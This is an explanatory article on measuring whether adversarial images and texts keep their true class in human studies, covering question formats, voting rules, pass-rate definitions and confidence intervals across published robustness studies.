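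The researchers made these images from MNIST digits by finding the most similar digit of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altering the original to look more like it. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on pixel changes. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a class as changed if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new one.

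| Budget | Made by | Images whose class changed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0% |
| Few pixels (L0) | software | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | software | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | software | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The successful few-pixel images differed from their originals in 25.9 pixels on average, fewer than the 32 pixels that Papernot and colleagues' attack typically changed and less than a quarter of their 112-pixel threshold. The choice of pixels matters more than the number changed.

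Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified defence. For at least 87% of the test images, the network is proven to keep the correct stored label under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 software-made images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even where people no longer think that label is right.

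Defences made this kind of error more common. For images whose class had changed within a budget of 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 never did. These figures come from only about twenty images, but every defended network in the study did worse than the undefended one.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematical model shows how a network can score well and still make these errors. Suppose two measurements, a and b, describe every digit. The first, a, is 0.5 for a 3 and −0.5 for a 5, and people tell the two digits apart only by the sign of a. The second, b, is 1 for almost every 3 and −1 for almost every 5 in the collected data. The budget allows each measurement to change by up to 0.6.

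| | a | b | People | Classifier using a | Classifier using b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After lowering a by 0.6 | −0.1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The script counts only "3" as correct in both rows. It therefore marks the classifier using a as fooled, even though that classifier gives the same answer as people, and marks the classifier using b as robust. Since no change of 0.6 can reverse the sign of b, a classifier that relies on b gets a nearly perfect robustness score. MNIST has similar measurements, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 and still works after L∞ changes of 0.4.

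In the toy example, a budget below 0.5 would solve the problem, but choosing a budget for real images is harder. Changing twenty well-placed pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while moving the whole 3 slightly sideways changes many more pixels and leaves it a 3. A budget that excludes the first change also excludes the second, so a classifier can pass the test and still fail on shifted digits. Raising the budget to include the shift would require the classifier to label the new 5 as a 3.

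A better measure of distance than the norm would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one without this defect would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new image by finding the closest labelled example.

Their human results cover only MNIST, where the maximum allowed pixel change was roughly ten times as large as 8/255. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand such large changes. For photographs, they cite other researchers' work, including a case in which an L∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

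More recent evidence on photographs comes from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. This result was partly built into the design, because each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers.

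The better test used 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were made without a limit on pixel changes, so we can't tell from them how often a small change alters the class. But the results suggest that classifiers trained against small changes still place the boundaries between classes some distance from where people do.

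### Two right answers in one photograph

The classifier's new label for an attacked photograph can be correct even though the photograph still shows its original class. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran a small-step untargeted attack on ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, using photographs from 20 classes. Its accuracy fell from 77.31% to 7.96%. They showed each attacked image and its new label to five Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether the label was relevant to the image. At least four of the five workers said yes for 22.01% of the labels.

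That percentage appears to refer to the images whose answers the attack changed from right to wrong. The attack raised the error rate from 22.69% to 92.04%, an increase of 69.35 points. Treating the accepted labels as correct lowered the error rate by 15.26 points, which is 22% of that increase.

ImageNet's creators labelled its pictures by searching the web for a class and having workers confirm that each picture contained it, but nobody listed what else was there. A photograph labelled "airliner" usually shows a wing as well, and "wing" is another ImageNet class. If a classifier gives "airliner" a score of 0.48 and "wing" a score of 0.45, an untargeted attack only has to change the scores slightly to reverse their order. The evaluation script then records a successful attack, although the picture shows both classes. In one of Stock and Cisse's examples, the attack changed "jeep" to "ambulance"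 by making the classifier give more weight to a red cross in the picture.

These images are still valid in Bartoldson and colleagues' sense, because the airliner is plainly visible. As with the dog and the tennis ball, the photograph had more than one correct label before the attack. A targeted attack mostly avoids this problem if its target class is unrelated to the picture, but Stock and Cisse did not test one.

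Some photographs have several correct labels, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer even without an attack. On unattacked images, the workers accepted about 58% of ResNet-101's supposed mistakes, which cut its error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. On attacked images they accepted only 22%, which suggests that most of the errors caused by the attack were real.

"Relevant" is also an easy standard to meet. When Stock and Cisse showed workers only the parts of each attacked image that had most influenced the classifier, acceptance rose from 22.01% to 30.80%. The smaller view sometimes drew attention to an overlooked object, such as a tripod, and sometimes removed the context that had made a label like "honeycomb" look wrong.

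## What people are asked, and how the question changes the answer

Stock and Cisse asked workers whether a proposed label was relevant to a picture. Someone looking at a picture of an airliner could reasonably accept "wing". If asked whether "airliner" or "wing" fit better, the same person would probably have chosen "airliner".

Studies of attacked images mostly use four kinds of question. For a picture that originally showed a dog, they look like this:

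| Question | Pass rate if people answer at random | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these k labels fits? | 1/k | People ruled out the other labels without recognising a dog |
| Is this a dog? | 50% | People tend to say yes, or another object is just as prominent |
| Is this a dog, something else, unclear, or nothing meaningful? | 25% | The form itself suggested "dog" |
| Do these two images show the same thing? | 50%, or 33% with an "unsure" option | People recognised the dog only because they could see the original |

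For yes-or-no questions, 50% is a poor baseline. People who can't tell what an image shows rarely answer at random, and someone who always says yes will judge that every image still shows its original class. Researchers can detect this bias by including some images with wrong labels. If people accept the label "dog" for 20% of teapot images, then 20% is the baseline for their score on the adversarial dog images.

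### The wrong answers on the list

A list of labels gives people some chance of being right by luck. Suppose a share p of them recognise the object and the rest pick at random from k labels. The share of correct answers is then

$$p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

If 70% of answers are correct, p is 40% with two labels, 60% with four and 67% with ten.

In practice people guess better than that. The clearest evidence comes from psychology experiments on fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a classifier confidently assigns to some class. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could work out which class the classifier had chosen. A fooling image has no original class to preserve, so these experiments don't produce a pass rate, but they are useful here because they used the same 48 images with four versions of the question. Dujmović, Malhotra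 and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, later calculated how often people agreed with the classifier in each version. The last column below applies the formula to these agreement figures.

| Question | Chance | Average agreement | p according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's label or a random one? | 50% | 74.2% | 48% |
| The classifier's first choice or its second? | 50% | 61.6% | 23% |
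| Which of 48 labels did the classifier choose? | 2.1% | 10.1% | 8% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 8% |

The last column falls from 48% to 8% because partial information helps more when the list of labels is short. If people either recognised an object or guessed at random, the column would be the same in every row. Zhou and Firestone give the example of an orange-yellow blob that the classifier calls a bagel. The colour is enough to choose "bagel" over "pinwheel", but not enough to pick it from 48 labels. Asking people to name the picture instead of predicting the classifier's answer made almost no difference.

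Dujmović and colleagues then tested how the wrong answers on offer affected agreement with the classifier, using ten of the images with four labels each. One group of 100 people saw the classifier's label alongside three random ones and agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time. Another 100 saw it alongside three labels that shared an obvious feature with the image, and agreed 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, this second group saw a fluorescent orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, with lighter, missile and table lamp as the alternatives.

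A patch of brown fur could be enough for people to label a badly smeared dog correctly if the other options are "teapot", "violin" and "ambulance", but they would have to recognise a dog if the others are "fox", "wolf" and "bear". The four-label test that Jiang and colleagues used included two distractors, so its difficulty depended partly on how much they resembled the original object.

### When the target class is missing from the list

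Suppose an attack has turned an image of a dog into a natural-looking zebra, and people must choose between "dog", "teapot" and "backpack". Most would presumably choose "dog" because it is the only animal, so an image that had completely lost its class would pass as a dog. Adding "zebra" to the list solves the problem for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack has no single target class, but the researchers can at least list the classifier's wrong answer.

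Zhou and Firestone also did the reverse and excluded the original class as an answer. They used 100 handwritten digits altered by the attack of Papernot and colleagues, whose own participants had mostly named such digits correctly. Zhou and Firestone asked people which digit each image could be, apart from the obvious one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people picked the classifier's answer 16% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected by chance.

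So these digits contain a faint trace of the target class, which people find slightly more often than chance when they can't choose the original class. An ordinary labelling question would not reveal this trace, because a 4 with a hint of a 7 is still a 4. That is the right outcome for judging whether the label is preserved, and a test that forbids the original class would be unfairly strict.

### "Something else" and "nothing meaningful"

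People who see no recognisable object need some way to say so, or their guesses will count as recognition. A single "other" option lets them, but it doesn't separate images that now show a different object from images that show nothing recognisable. If one attack turned a photo of a dog into a natural-looking zebra and another turned it into an unreadable blur, people would choose "other" for both.

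Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, distinguished these cases. They told people the original class and asked which of four descriptions fitted the image best: it shows that class, it shows something else, it is unclear what it shows, or it shows nothing meaningful. The zebra would fall under "something else", and the blur under one of the last two.

The attack starts from a picture made by BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and changes the values inside the generator. It allows only a tiny change at first, then loosens the limit step by step until the classifier gives a randomly chosen target class. Dunn and colleagues assumed that small changes of this kind would usually not change the picture's original class, and used the form to check this.

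The labeller first saw the unattacked picture with the class that the generator was supposed to draw, and saw the attacked version only after agreeing that the picture showed that class. The labeller rejected a supposed piece of velvet and a supposed spotted salamander at this stage, so the attack did not cause those rejections. The labeller accepted an unattacked Komodo dragon but no longer saw one after the attack had made the classifier answer "overskirt", a failure that the attack did cause.

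Screening can change the pass rate considerably. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures, the labeller rejects 20 before the attack, and the attack ruins 16 of the other 80. The pass rate is 80% among the screened pictures. Without screening, it would be 64%, assuming that the attack doesn't repair any of the bad pictures. The lower figure includes the generator's failures as well as the attack's, so it is the one to use for estimating how many usable images the whole procedure yields.

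Dunn and colleagues plot the attack's success at each size of change, both with and without the images that had lost their class, but they don't give the share of images that kept their class at each size. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the same team says that, overall, people had judged around 80% of the attacked images to have kept their label. They add that a slower search, which finds smaller changes, would raise this share.

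An overall figure can hide a lot because some classifiers took much more change to fool than others. Among the images that kept their class, fooling an ordinary ResNet-50 took an average change of 4.2, measured on the generator's internal values. For each of the other three classifiers, two of which were trained to resist pixel changes, the average was 35 or 36.

One person judged every image in the 2020 study, without knowing what the judgements were for. This kept the standard consistent, but it also made the results depend on that person's idea of what counts as a Komodo dragon.

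### With the original in view

Dunn and colleagues showed labellers the attacked image beside the original they had just accepted, so the labellers knew the object's name and what it looked like before the attack. A dark smear is much easier to accept as a camera when the original image of the camera is next to it, so some images may have passed that people would not have recognised without the original.

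Zhang and colleagues showed five annotators two images and asked whether they showed the "same item". Annotators were to answer yes if the overall shapes closely matched and no if one object looked excessively distorted. A few added or missing accessories didn't matter as long as the item was essentially the same.

These rules suit an attack that puts an object in a new setting, but they make "same" ambiguous. Two corgi puppies in similar poses have nearly the same shape, so an annotator who follows the rule on shape could judge two different dogs to be the same. If the attacker claims to preserve one particular puppy, the test is too lenient. The instructions would have to mention its markings, and the researchers would need to include some pairs of different puppies to check whether people can tell them apart.

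*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) alters the images in exercises so that AI models get the answers wrong while people can still solve them. It checked such images both with and without the original in view. In one check, each assessor saw only the clean or the altered version of a question, without knowing which. In the other, three annotators compared all 300 pairs and judged whether both images contained the same answerable content, answering "same", "unsure" or "different". Both checks suggested that most images had kept what people needed to answer the question.

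The first check is better evidence that an altered image can be understood on its own, because viewers can't fill in missing details from the original. The second is better at catching small changes, such as a 3 in a diagram becoming an 8. A person who sees only the altered diagram may read the 8 without suspecting that anything is wrong.

In the paired check, 97.8% of the decisive answers (those other than "unsure") were "same". Leaving out the "unsure" answers can raise this figure noticeably. If 100 of the 900 judgements had been "unsure", about 87% of all answers would have been "same". Leaving them out is reasonable if people were unsure about the question, but less so if the attack had made the image hard to read.

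### Attacked images first

People can also remember the original image. Someone who has just labelled a clear photograph of a horse may recognise a distorted copy from the pose or the background.

Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*, guarded against this by showing the attacked images before the clean ones. Their method, ScoreAG, uses a diffusion model to alter photographs or generate new pictures so that they fool a classifier. They recruited 60 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to label 200 small CIFAR-10 images. People could choose one of the ten classes or "Other / I don't know", and the most common answer for each image counted as its human label.

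| Images (50 of each) | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Real photographs after the attack | 2% | 94% |
| Synthetic pictures | 94% | 94% |
| Synthetic pictures made to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

People still gave the original class for 47 of the 50 altered photographs, although the average change was 36% larger than the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. They failed to give the correct class for 15 of the 50 images from the fully synthetic attack. Human accuracy counts both "Other / I don't know" and a wrong class as errors, so we can't tell from it how many of those 15 were unrecognisable and how many clearly showed something else.

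Part of the gap between 94% and 70% may arise because Kollovieh and colleagues kept only adversarial synthetic images that the classifier got wrong. If the generator is asked for a horse but draws a deer, and the classifier correctly answers "deer", the picture counts as a successful attack. The generator's own mistakes are therefore more common among the selected pictures than in its output as a whole. Such mistakes do occur, since people rejected 3 of the 50 ordinary synthetic pictures, but the study can't in its results separate them from damage done by the attack.

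When attacked images were shown first, people had practised on the harder images by the time they reached the clean ones, and they may also have been tired. Practice would make the attack look more harmful than it was, while tiredness would do the opposite. *Fighting Fire with Fire* avoided both problems by showing each person only one version of an image, but this takes more people.

### One set-up, two questions

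*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* asked workers two questions in similar set-ups. The pass rate was 99.2% when they were asked to label the images and just over 70% when they were asked whether the images were real or fake. For the labelling task, each worker saw nine images on a page with the possible labels.

The majority label was correct slightly more often when the attack changed only the fine random detail (99.7%) than when it changed the broader style (98.7%). Style changes can alter the colours or viewpoint and add or remove objects, and workers mislabelled or could not recognise a few of the resulting images. The images covered ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats, so no other category closely resembled a cat. Workers might have made more mistakes with a list of animals.

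Small flaws matter more when people are asked whether an image is real than when they are asked what it shows. A bedroom with a warped lamp is still obviously a bedroom, but the lamp shows that the image is fake. The results of random guessing also differ. Choosing randomly among twelve categories would be right about 8% of the time, while answering "real or fake?" randomly would label half the images real.

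### A glance or a long look

People may answer the same question about the same image differently if they have less time. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people each picture for about a sixteenth of a second. A rapid series of random patterns followed each picture to cut short further processing. People then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

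The attack had an L∞ budget of 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, large enough for people to notice the change on the screen. It was designed to fool ten networks at once, on the theory that a change that works on many networks is more likely to work on people too. In sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones.

That alone could mean that the attack had only made the pictures harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore tested the same changes flipped upside down, so that they were equally strong but no longer lined up with the picture. The flipped changes almost never altered the networks' answers. Of the 35 participants, 22 did worse with the real attack than with the flipped version, so the pattern of the change seems to matter as well as its strength.

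The study also included pictures for which neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three pairs of classes tested. The effect was clear when they answered quickly but not slowly. As with the attacked digits, removing the correct answer revealed an influence of the target class that an ordinary labelling question would probably miss.

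Elsayed and colleagues argue that their attack preserved the class because people with unlimited time still see the original object. Their evidence for this is weaker than for brief viewing. They mostly invite readers to look at the examples. For an image of a spider that people often mistook for a snake, they also compared the brief test with an email survey of 13 participants who could look for longer.

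If the claim is right, the same image can fail when people only glance at it and pass when they look longer. Which result matters depends on how long people will have to look at the image in practice. A driver may only glance at a road sign, while a moderator can study a reported photograph for as long as needed. A short viewing time also lowers accuracy on clean images, so a time-limited pass rate means little unless it is reported with the accuracy on clean images under the same time limit.

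### Dog, or Chesapeake Bay retriever

Most people can't identify many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". If someone labels an adversarial image of that breed as "Labrador", the attack may have changed how the dog looks, or the person may not know the breeds. A low pass rate can therefore result from people not knowing the classes rather than from the attack changing the images.

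Elsayed and colleagues merged ImageNet classes into six familiar ones: dog, cat, spider, snake, broccoli and cabbage. Kollovieh and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its ten classes need no expertise. Dunn and colleagues kept the fine classes but gave their labeller a button that opened a web image search for the class name. With that help, the labeller could judge that an image still showed a Blenheim spaniel after the attack had made the classifier label it "black-and-tan coonhound".

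The definition from Fazlija and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it ignores the stored label and compares the label people most often give the image before the attack with the one they most often give it afterwards. If people call the retriever a Labrador both times, the label counts as preserved, even though it was wrong from the start.

Comparing the most common label before and after the attack works less well when people are split between two similar dog breeds. Suppose 45% call the original a malamute and 40% call it a husky, and after the attack the figures are 41% and 44%. The most common label has changed, so the image fails the test, although 85% of people saw a sled dog both times. Merging the two breeds before counting the votes would prevent this.

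But merging classes can also hide a real change of class. Suppose an attack turns the Chesapeake Bay retriever into a convincing golden retriever, and the classifier answers "golden retriever". People who only have to say "dog" will judge that the image still shows its original class. The evaluation script will record a successful attack because the answer doesn't match the stored breed, even though the classifier correctly named the breed the image now shows.

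The remedy is to give people and the classifier the same classes. Elsayed and colleagues converted their networks' outputs into the six broad classes they used for people, so changing one breed into another could not count as success. Similarly, *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* accepted any relevant ImageNet class as correct when it tested a certified ImageNet classifier on its images of cars and cats. If an attack is meant to make a classifier confuse one breed with another, however, the annotators need to know the breeds or at least have reference pictures to compare.

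## From individual votes to a reported pass rate

Several people usually judge each attacked image, so researchers need a rule for turning their answers into a pass or a fail. Suppose each annotator independently has an 80% chance of recognising the dog in an attacked picture. Under majority voting with three annotators, the picture passes if all three recognise the dog or exactly two do:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

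If the rule requires all three annotators to recognise the dog, the probability falls to 0.512, even though the picture and the annotators are the same. The table gives the chance of passing under five rules, for pictures that 80%, 60% or 40% of people recognise.

| Rule | 80% recognise it | 60% recognise it | 40% recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| All three | 51.2% | 21.6% | 6.4% |
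| Majority of five | 94.2% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| At least four of five | 73.7% | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| All five | 32.8% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Under majority voting, one of the two common rules, a larger panel shows more reliably whether most people recognise the dog. Under the other rule, unanimity, each extra annotator makes the picture more likely to fail, so "all annotators agreed" means little unless the paper says how many there were.

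A strict rule can favor the attack. Stock and Cisse counted the classifier's new label as correct, rather than as a success for the attack, only if four of five workers accepted it. Lowering the threshold to three could only have increased the number of labels counted as correct and reduced the attack's genuine successes.

Some researchers average scores instead of counting votes. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, studied word-replacement attacks on text classifiers. Five annotators rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that the original and altered sentences had similar meanings, and a pair passed if its average was at least 2.5. Under this rule, a pair can pass even when most annotators disagree that the meanings are similar. For example, scores of 4, 4, 2, 2 and 2 average 2.8.

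### Some images are hard for everyone

The figures in the table assume that annotators' answers are independent. Real votes are not, mainly because some attacked pictures are obvious to everyone and others baffle everyone. In each of the three sets below, an individual annotator recognises 80% of the pictures on average:

| Set of pictures | Majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of people recognise each picture | 89.6% | 51.2% |
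| Everyone recognises half of the pictures, and 60% of people recognise each of the others | 82.4% | 60.8% |
| Everyone recognises 80% of the pictures, and nobody recognises the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the last set, the voting rule makes no difference. The average accuracy of individuals alone therefore does not determine the pass rate under majority voting or unanimity.

The votes on the carrier images show this kind of dependence. Jiang and colleagues used three annotators, the least accurate of whom failed to choose the original object in 0.26% of the 5,400 images. If all three had been that inaccurate and their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of images on which at least two failed would have been about 0.1. There were two such images. That is a small number, but independent mistakes would produce two or more in only about one in 200 studies of this size.

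Annotators can also make the same mistake because they use the same form, for example one that leaves out the target class. Adding more annotators would make the result look more certain without correcting the mistake.

### Unanimity in the bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues planned an unusually strict rule for their contest. At least three paid judges would say whether each submitted image contained a bird, or a depiction of one, anywhere, and then answer the same question about bicycles. Each question had four possible answers, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". A judge who chose one of the definite answers also had to be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite.

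An image counted as an unambiguous bird only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for the bird and "definitely no" for the bicycle. The largest bird also had to fill at least half of the image, with nothing in front of it and no part outside the frame. It had to be real, not a toy or a painting, though the rules allowed photorealistic computer renderings. Together, these conditions cover the nameable, main-subject and no-rival tests, with bicycles as the only possible rival.

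Such strictness made sense because a single valid image was enough to break a defence. Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days, so a defender could lose the prize if one image was wrongly accepted. Wrongly rejecting an image would matter less, because the attacker could upload a similar one. In a research paper, however, nobody resubmits the rejected images, and each wrong rejection lowers the pass rate.

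Resubmission would also have weakened the rule, because each team could submit up to ten attacks a day. Suppose each judge had a 40% chance of accepting a doubtful picture and all judgements were independent. All three judges would accept the picture 6.4% of the time, but if a team submitted ten near-copies, at least one would pass about 48% of the time.

The contest's appeal process offered some protection against this. A defender who thought an accepted image was ambiguous could appeal to a review board of researchers who had helped organise the contest. The board would either ask more judges or decide for itself. It could also overrule the judges in exceptional cases, but had to explain why publicly. Before awarding the main prize, it would check every submitted image to confirm that the ones the judges had rejected were invalid.

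The full contest seems never to have opened. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, said it would begin once someone had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up round. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% against all three when allowed to decline a fifth of the images. In April 2020, Brown and colleagues announced on the project page that the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the contest. The last change to the project's code came that September, according to a July 2024 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The team used the unanimity rule to choose the contest's ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles, but apparently never to judge a prize attack.

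Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that unrestricted attacks have received "some study", but that the vast majority of research has stayed with norm-bounded attacks, which keep to a pixel budget. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, had helped to propose the contest.

### Which images the percentage covers

Suppose an attack makes 200 attempts, 160 of them fool the classifier, and people still recognise the original object in 130 of those 160. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 80%, the pass rate among the successes is 81%, and the joint success rate is 65% (130 of 200).

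If people judge all 200 outputs, the pass rate can be higher than it is for the successful attacks alone. The attack may have barely changed the images in its 40 failed attempts. If people recognise the object in all 40, a pass rate of 170/200 (85%) over all outputs means a pass rate of 130/160 (81%) for the successful attacks.

The difference can be much larger for a weak attack. Suppose only 20 of the 200 attempts fool the classifier, and people recognise the object in five of those 20. If they also recognise it in all 180 failures, the pass rate is 92.5% over all outputs but 25% among the successes, and the joint success rate is 2.5%.

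Something similar happened with software scores in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared several methods of generating adversarial pictures from text descriptions. The researchers measured how similar each picture was to an unattacked version, with 1 meaning identical. In one test, AdvDiff had the best similarity score of the five methods, 0.992, but its attack success rate (ASR) was only 1.8%, so that score came almost entirely from failed attacks. In another test, its ASR was 44.4% and its similarity score fell to 0.312. Hu and colleagues disregarded methods with an ASR below 5% when they compared similarity.

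For some attacks, the images that fail to fool the classifier could be the most damaged ones. The winning entry in the 2021 competition, described by Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, increased its pixel budget in steps from 4 to 64, on a scale of 0 to 255, until a separate group of classifiers had almost no confidence in the true class. If their confidence never fell that far, the image received the largest budget and might still fail to fool the competition's classifier. For an attack like this, including the failures could make the pass rate lower than it is for the successes alone.

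Liu and colleagues also note that a total score over all attempts equals the ASR multiplied by the average score among the successes. The competition's winners scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000, or 44.2%. Their successes averaged 2.85 out of 5, or 57%, so their ASR in the final must have been about 78%. GoodAdv, the runner-up, scored 2,114, or 42.3%. Its successes averaged 2.3 out of 5, or 46%, so its ASR must have been about 92%.

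Chen and colleagues, the organisers, attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of its images, since it had the lowest ASR of the top five teams in both earlier rounds. In the final, however, the averages suggest that GoodAdv fooled the classifier more often than the winners did, but with images that people rated lower.

The joint rate can also change which attack looks best. Herel and colleagues, who call it the "real ASR", estimated it for two versions of an attack on a film-review classifier. The versions differed only in the software used to filter out sentences whose meaning had changed.

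| Filter | ASR | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An existing filter | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| The filter from Herel and colleagues | 89.0% | 61.4% |

The version with the existing filter fooled the classifier more often, but most of its successes changed the meaning. On longer reviews from Yelp, the same version had an attack success rate of 90.5% and a joint rate of 7.2%.

### Clean images and the same voting rule

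Researchers comparing attacked images with clean ones have to apply the same voting rule to both. Suppose individual annotators recognise 90% of clean images and 80% of attacked ones. If a paper reports the individual rate for the clean images but the majority vote of five for the attacked ones, the second figure could reach 94%. The attack would then appear to have made the images easier to recognise.

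Using the same pictures before and after the attack lets researchers see which pictures the attack ruined, as well as how far the average fell. Suppose people recognised 90 of 100 pictures before the attack and 76 afterwards. The attack could have ruined exactly 14, or ruined 16 and by chance made two others clearer.

### How precise is 94%?

In the study by Kollovieh and colleagues, people still recognised 47 of 50 altered photographs, or 94%. Another 50 photographs from the same attack might have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

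The simplest formula gives an interval from 87.4% to 100.6%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed share p̂ among n images, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 47 out of 50, the interval runs from about 84% to 98%. People recognised all 50 of the clean photographs, for which the interval is 93% to 100%. The two intervals overlap, and a difference of three images is too small to establish that the attack made the photographs harder to recognise. With 470 out of 500, the pass rate would still be 94%, but the interval would narrow to between 92% and 96%.

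Having several people judge each image adds less information than it may seem to. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns, choosing from ten classes. There were 25 photographs at each difficulty level, and average accuracy was above 93% at every level.

If all six people saw the same 25 photographs, they gave 150 answers at each level, and 140 correct answers would be 93.3%. Treating the answers as 150 independent trials gives an interval from 88% to 96%. But if people nearly always agree about a photograph, six answers provide little more information than one. With an effective sample of 25, the interval is 77% to 98%. The right interval lies between these two, and its width depends on how often people disagreed.

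A large number of images can't make up for a small number of people. In the carrier study, 5,398 of 5,400 images passed, for which the Wilson formula gives an interval from 99.87% to 99.99%. That interval would be reasonable for 5,400 unrelated images judged by a changing group of people, but these images show only 20 objects, and the same three people judged them all. The interval doesn't cover the possibility that other people or objects would give a different result.

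*How Real Is Real?* (2024), an early description of the SCOOTER framework, says that few papers on unrestricted attacks include human studies, and that none of those studies gives statistically significant results. This criticism is too harsh if it includes studies of whether people can name the object, because Song and colleagues had workers label about 10,000 images for each certified classifier, which puts the sampling error for images below one percentage point. The criticism is fairer for claims that people can't tell an image was modified, which is what SCOOTER measures. The later benchmark by Fazlija and colleagues contains more than 30,000 ratings.

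### When a tiger shark is close enough

A joint success rate also depends on which of the classifier's answers count as wrong. If an attack starts from the instruction "great white shark" and the classifier answers "tiger shark", an ordinary ImageNet evaluation counts the attack as a success. Hu and colleagues consider this standard too easy to meet, because confusing two kinds of shark may not show that the attack would work in a realistic setting.

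The researchers grouped ImageNet's labels under broader ones using WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They removed overly broad categories by hand and kept one level on each remaining branch. For instance, "canoe" comes under "boat". In this coarser task, an attack on an image of a great white shark succeeds only if the classifier labels it as something other than a shark.

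Hu and colleagues tested five methods on both tasks. Each method made its pictures with the help of a surrogate, a classifier that the attacker can inspect, and the researchers then averaged the results over six classifiers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the ASRs were:

| Method | ImageNet labels | Coarser labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% |
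| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| AdvDiff | 4.9% | 1.8% |

SD-NAE is well ahead of VENOM on ImageNet labels but slightly behind it on the coarser labels.

The researchers generated new pictures for the coarser task, with instructions that named both the broad and the specific class, so the 14-point fall from 62.0% to 47.9% is not the share of attacks that had merely confused similar classes. To find that share, they would have had to score the same pictures twice, once with each set of labels.

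These ASRs also exclude pictures whose unattacked version the classifier got wrong. Without this correction, the ASR for Hu and colleagues' own method on ImageNet labels would be 84.9%, because the classifiers named the correct class for only 15.1% of its attacked pictures.

Broader labels don't help when the classifier correctly names something else in the picture. "Wing" would still be wrong for a photograph of an airliner, because a wing is part of an airliner, not a kind of one. Broad labels are also unsuitable if the classifier's job is to count shark species, because mistaking one species for another could count as correct.

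### The minimum for each criterion

Readers need enough information to recalculate the percentage and see what it covers. The right-hand column shows a minimal report for the earlier example of 200 attempts. The details about the question, the judges and the clean images are invented.

| What to report | Example for the "nameable" criterion |
|---|---|
| Question and possible answers | "What does this show?", with ten animals, "something else" and "nothing recognisable" |
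| Judges and voting rule | 40 people in total, five per image, at least three of whom must choose "dog" |
| Wrong answers that count | Any answer from the classifier that is not a breed of dog |
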